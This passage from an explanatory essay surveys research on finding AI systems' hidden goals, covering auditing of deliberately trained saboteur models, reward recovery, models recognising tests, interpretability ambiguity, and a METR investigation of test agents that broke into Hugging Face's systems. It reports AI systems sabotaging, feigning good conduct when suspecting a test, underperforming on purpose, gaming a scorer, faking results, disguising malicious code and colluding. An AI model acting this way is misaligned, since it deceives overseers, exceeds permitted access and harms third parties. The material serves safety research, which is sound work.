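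Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an easier case. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two innocent versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who had two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. The tester's own report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had scored most of the incriminating conversations correctly individually, but averaging the scores obscured them because all five models behaved erratically in many other conversations.

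Auditing is even harder when the condition is narrower. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits which only queried the models detected a secret loyalty only when the auditors knew whom it favoured, and rarely even then.

### Computing a reward from text

Auditors describe an objective in words, but inverse reinforcement learning can produce a reward function, which researchers can compare with the one used in training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then, without using the classifier, they trained a new scorer to rate the trained models' non-toxic outputs above the original models' toxic outputs.

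The recovered rewards correctly sorted 84.15% of test sentences into toxic and non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, according to the labels in a public dataset. These figures don't measure how close the recovered rewards were to the original. Both sorted the sentences slightly better than the original classifier did, so they can't have been copies of it.

Two reward functions can both classify sentences perfectly and still imply different behaviour. Suppose one gives 1 to every non-toxic answer and −1 to every toxic one, while the other gives 1 and −100. Both have an accuracy of 100%. Suppose also that a model can either say nothing, for a reward of 0, or give an answer that has a 10% chance of being toxic. The expected reward for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 under the first function and 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 under the second, so a model should answer if it maximises the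 first and say nothing if it maximises the second.

Joselowitz and colleagues found this kind of variety in their results. They kept 60 versions of the scorer for the smaller model, from successive stages of its training. Eight of these sorted sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence. The researchers regard the variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, which is reasonable if the goal is to train a model. When the researchers trained the smaller model afresh with a recovered reward, the probability of toxic output on one benchmark fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% for the original reward. However, an auditor trying to identify the reward the model was trained on would still have eight candidates to choose from.

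The researchers also had a large advantage in this experiment because they knew that the training was about toxicity and built their pairs of outputs around it. They recommend that anyone studying an unfamiliar model choose prompts that bring out the property of interest, but this requires a good guess about what that property is.

*IR³* (2026) describes a method that needs less of a hint. It trains a scorer to pick out the one response in a set that came from the model after training, when all the others came from an earlier version. The method assumes that training multiplies the probability of each response by e raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 10% to 30% and lowers that of another from 20% to 10%. The first probability has tripled and the second has halved, so the rewards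 must differ by ln 3 − ln 0.5, or about 1.8.

Adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt would make no difference, so the method can't compare responses to different prompts. As with Cao and colleagues' formula, some reward always fits if both models give every response a nonzero probability, even if developers changed the model by editing its weights at random.

### How well models recognise tests

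All these experiments rely on the system behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that a finite set of tests can't rule out that a model reacts to signs of being tested, so it matters how well current models can detect those signs.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about the origin of each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the transcript's score. They report the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89,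 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study did better than the company's other models, so later models may well do better still.

Such figures depend on the choice of transcripts and questions. Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like tests. In an experiment with six models, which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues adjusted for both problems, but only partly for the first.

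The paper's benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. The paper distinguishes this ability from a tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. Recognising a test is also easier for a model reading a finished transcript than for one in the middle of a task.

Evidence of the tendency comes mostly from models' written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, in which the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite a 2026 study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, which found that during training aimed only at improving its capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed. Counting such remarks gives a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In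 several other studies they cite, altering the internal activity associated with this recognition changed the models' behaviour on safety tests.

In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, someone demanded that one of the saboteurs release a model without permission. The saboteur considered whether the demand was a test, reasoned that refusing might win it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and refused. An honest model would have refused too, so the auditor could have learned nothing about the saboteur's objective from the refusal alone, and only its written reasoning revealed that objective.

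Developers can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic measured how often a language model acting as judge mistook a transcript from an automated audit for one from real use when shown both. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. In scenarios that tempted the audited model to cheat, the error rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing system could use real instructions, tools and code. In very high-stakes or implausible scenarios, the request itself was the main sign of a test, and realistic surroundings couldn't disguise it.

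### Implanted objectives and ordinary ones

Researchers deliberately implanted the secrets in nearly all the language models in these experiments. Objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier to find in one respect, because training on a narrow subject changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. But they also trained their models specifically to withstand interrogation, and a model with an accidental objective might never have had such training.

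The results also vary greatly with how the behaviours were implanted. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours when models had learned them from documents and received the weaker training to conceal them, but only 22.2% when models had learned them from example conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which case is closer in difficulty to auditing a future model, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often real audits would succeed.

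Taylor and colleagues give a different reason for calling their models an imperfect proxy. Another model might deliberately do badly on a test as part of a plan, whereas theirs simply do worse when the password is missing. They implanted the behaviour directly because future systems may not need to reason in writing about when to underperform. They accept that this assumption is probably too pessimistic about present systems.

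The objective in the game by Marks and colleagues is more realistic, because models do learn to exploit the mistakes of reward models. Excessive agreement with users is a familiar example. The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right is more realistic still, because nobody implanted it. But that also meant Langosco and colleagues knew only what they had rewarded. They had to infer from the agent's behaviour what it had learned, which is the inference that experiments of this kind are supposed to check.

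Bricken and colleagues had the same difficulty when they moved their automated auditors from test models to a real one. One auditor found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. It also found several notable behaviours in Claude Opus 4 before that model was released, but researchers had no list of the behaviours it had missed there.

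## Evidence from a system's internals and training

If the coin is the only yellow thing in the corridor, even a complete record of the agent's moves can't show whether it seeks the coin or yellow things. But a developer usually has other evidence. The developer knows what the training rewarded and can inspect and change the activity inside the network. If the agent is a language model, the developer can also read what it wrote before it acted.

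### Swapping colour and shape

Suppose the agent's network uses two groups of neurons to find its target. One signals which cell contains something yellow, and the other signals which cell contains something coin-shaped. Both groups indicate the same cell on all 20 inputs.

An experimenter puts the agent in cell 3 and records the network's activity with the coin in cell 1, then with the coin in cell 5. The experimenter then reruns the network with the colour neurons set to their values from the first recording and the shape neurons set to their values from the second. If the agent goes left, it is following colour, and if it goes right, it is following shape. No input puts the network in this mixed state, so the complete record has no row for it.

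The experimenter has to change colour and shape separately. Suppose a later group of neurons combines the colour and shape signals and encodes the target's cell. Copying this group's activity from one run to another will make the agent head for the copied cell. This shows that the neurons control where the agent goes, but not whether they encode the coin's cell or the yellow thing's cell, because the two are the same in every run the experimenter could copy from.

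Even the colour and shape test identifies only the cue the agent uses. An agent that follows colour might still have coins as its goal and use their colour to find them, just as a frog might want flies but be unable to tell them from pellets.

Researchers also train classifiers, known as probes, to detect goals from a network's activity. Xu and Rivera, for example, trained probes to distinguish models given sparse feedback in training from those given dense feedback, and took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that probes, like behavioural tests, cannot easily distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it. A probe trained to detect coins may instead detect yellow things if every coin in its training examples is yellow.

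### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network uses and where in the network it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria lead to a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

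There are several ways to compute XOR. One program works out "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if only "A or B" is true. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. If both inputs are 1, both programs output 0, but the intermediate statements are both true in the first program and both false in the second.

Some researchers start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task by itself. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way consistent with their interpretation of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

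Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that might carry it out. They test a proposed match by swapping values between runs. In the program that uses "A or B" and "A and B", suppose both inputs are 1, and researchers replace the value of "A and B" with its value from a second run, where the inputs are 1 and 0. This changes "A and B" from 1 to 0 and the output from 0 to 1. If the network runs this program, copying the activity of the corresponding neurons from the second run into the first should also change its output from 0 to 1. The share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in the network, including some for each.

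Some differences between explanations are trivial. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that does nothing turns one faithful circuit into another. Méloux and colleagues avoided the most obvious double counting, such as exchanging the labels 0 and 1, and still found many explanations. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. They found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute up to four logic gates at once, so networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

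Nobody can search a whole language model like this, but researchers can test every combination of a few neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz then replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with what it was when the model was asked only for the main character. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", for 28 of the 32 questions. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

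Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer, and for 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This result relies on the models' scores for the two answers, because Yavuz did not check the separate subsets by having the models write out their replies.

### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

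The swapping test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's states so that corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activity of a layer before looking for the variable in it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens if this transformation can be any reversible function.

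They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, under a few conditions. It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts. Every layer must keep enough information to distinguish all the inputs and must have, for each output, some pattern of activity that would lead to it. The network must also have enough neurons, suitably arranged, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

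In the corridor, if each of the 20 inputs produces different activity in some layer, an unrestricted transformation can work like a table with 20 rows, giving each pattern of activity whatever value the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can convert the result into a pattern of activity that makes the agent move as the algorithm would. A perfect match is then not evidence that the network carries out the algorithm, because the transformation is doing so.

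Sutter and colleagues found such matches in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". Their algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose the answer. With a flexible transformation, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although those models couldn't do the task. In another experiment, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, apparently because the transformation was not flexible enough.

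The usual way to prevent this is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. A rotation preserves the distances between patterns of activity, so it can't relabel them one by one as a table can. With this restriction, the match for a 410-million-parameter model improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task, and became nearly perfect only at the end of training.

But a researcher who allows only linear transformations assumes that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't, so the researcher may miss a variable that the network uses. Allowing any transformation can lead a researcher to find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these extremes.

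Testing a match on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues found the transformation with one set of names and tested it on another, the match failed. Similarly, someone who claims to have found "the coin's cell" in the agent's network should be able to find it with the same transformation in a corridor not used in the search.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Methods for studying brains or trained networks are hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. A nearly identical version powered an Atari games console. A simulation gave the researchers the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

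They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, but these transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, and are not specialised for any game. Similarly, if disabling a neuron stops the corridor agent from ever reaching the coin, the neuron may only help the agent to move and have nothing to do with coins.

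Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they do little to explain how the chip processes information.

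The chip has a correct description in terms of registers, adders and instructions, so the failure doesn't show that its internals are ambiguous. Jonas and Kording recorded it only while it was starting up games, and they thought that disabling transistors would reveal more if the chip could be made to repeat a single operation. They also suggested that a correct guess about its structure would be fairly easy to test. An observer who has already narrowed the corridor agent's goal to coins or yellow things has this easier task of testing a guess.

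### Choosing between explanations

One response to having several explanations is to accept more than one. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works, as long as the explanations make the same predictions in every situation the engineer cares about. "It follows colour" and "it follows shape" give different predictions for a yellow ball, so an engineer who expects yellow balls has to choose between them.

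Choosing the simplest explanation may not help. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron in a circuit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation.

A better approach is to find an intervention for which the explanations make different predictions, as the experimenter did by swapping colour and shape. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the abundance of explanations as a failure of statistical identifiability, and shows that in one kind of case, adding interventions on single components restores a unique answer. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) explains that the interventions may have to be internal because different mechanisms can respond identically to every change in the variables an experimenter can observe from outside.

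The result also depends on how the experimenter intervenes. Suppose the corridor agent heads for a cell if either its colour neurons or its shape neurons indicate that cell. Disabling either group alone doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so neither seems to matter. But if the experimenter disables both groups and then restores either one, the agent can find the coin again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this pattern for components that work in parallel. When all the components have to work, disabling them one at a time identifies every one, but disabling them all and restoring one identifies none.

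Yavuz gives an example of how the wrong intervention can mislead. A small language model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Someone who had only set them to zero could easily have concluded that they did.

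### What the rewards leave open

Even a log of the layout, the agent's moves and the reward in every training round may not show which goal the agent learned. If the coin was the only yellow thing in every round, the rewards did not favour pursuing coins over pursuing yellow things. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn given its architecture, its starting weights and the order of the training examples. This is how training that rewarded only coins could produce CoinRun agents that ran to the right.

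Knowing the reward would reveal more if the training had included cases where the goals conflict. Suppose one round in a hundred also contained a yellow ball that ended the round without a reward if touched, and the ball was closer than the coin in half of those rounds. An agent that went to the nearest yellow thing would miss the coin in one round out of 200. Training would discourage this only weakly, and a developer who saw a 99.5% success rate might blame the failures on clumsiness. If the balls always lay on the left and the agent had already learned to go right, it would never touch one and so never learn that balls bring no reward.

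A training log can show that training discouraged a goal, but not that the agent lacks it. It also can't rule out that the agent collects coins only because it expects its developers to keep agents that collect them.

Training data is also a useful source of hypotheses, as it was in the auditing games. But a document that describes a habit is only a clue that the model has it, since a model can be trained on such a description without acquiring the habit.

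### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A corridor agent that did this might write "the coin is on my right" or "there is something yellow on my right", which could distinguish between two goals that would produce the same moves. But the written reasoning is also behaviour, and a lookup table could print the same words.

An experimenter can test whether the text influences the agent's moves by changing "right" to "left" and seeing whether the agent turns round. But this doesn't show whether "coin" correctly describes the agent's goal. Replacing "the coin" with "something yellow" wouldn't show this either, because an agent with either goal would go the same way in the corridor.

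In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why they did it. The investigators had to infer a motive from written reasoning. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

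Each agent's task was to attack a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents hoped to find records of other attempts at the test on Hugging Face's systems. METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although their interest in the records could reasonably suggest that they wanted to copy the answers.

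The agents' earlier discoveries support this conclusion. They had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal it. Many were also confident that their task was impossible to solve in the permitted way, in which case there was no legitimate solution to copy. They thought they still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had got it.

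As far as METR could tell, this belief was false, and the scorer would have accepted the flags. An observer who saw only the agents' actions would have seen that they had a winning answer and didn't submit it, as if they didn't want to win. Their written reasoning revealed the belief, which explained their behaviour as an attempt to get a passing score.

The text also helps to explain why some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempts but would give the others information. In one message, an agent recruiting volunteers argued that the recipient had already seen its flag by illegitimate means and so had no score left to lose. An agent that believed this could help the others without lowering its own score, so its help doesn't necessarily show that it cared more about the group than about its score. It would still need some reason to help, and METR found that the agents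 were generally inclined to help their peers.

A reader commenting on an essay in Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the incident, suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so. This is largely compatible with METR's account, since learning about the scorer was also a means to an end. But the instructions allowed only one way of attacking each program, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. If they were trying to complete the task, they must have understood the task as getting a passing score.

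These conclusions are more trustworthy if the agents had no reason to disguise their reasoning. The agents were very interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results from small experiments with doing so. But they didn't seem interested in manipulating their written reasoning. One wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts at all, and an agent that thinks nobody reads its reasoning has little reason to lie in it.

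Other models may be less open, like the one in the auditing game that learned to hide its motive. Written reasoning can also be incomplete without being false. Finding a motive in a model's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence that the model has it than not finding it is evidence that the model doesn't.

Interpreting the text introduces further errors. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR's investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could but expected that some mistakes remained, and they could not rule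 out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

METR couldn't say why the attacking agents were so unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, and the agents may have known this. Reinforcement learning may have taught them not to worry about it, or they may have got the idea from a paper about the test. The investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Retraining the model without the suspect runs could show whether the behaviour returns, but a single comparison could not separate the effect of those runs from chance differences between the two models.
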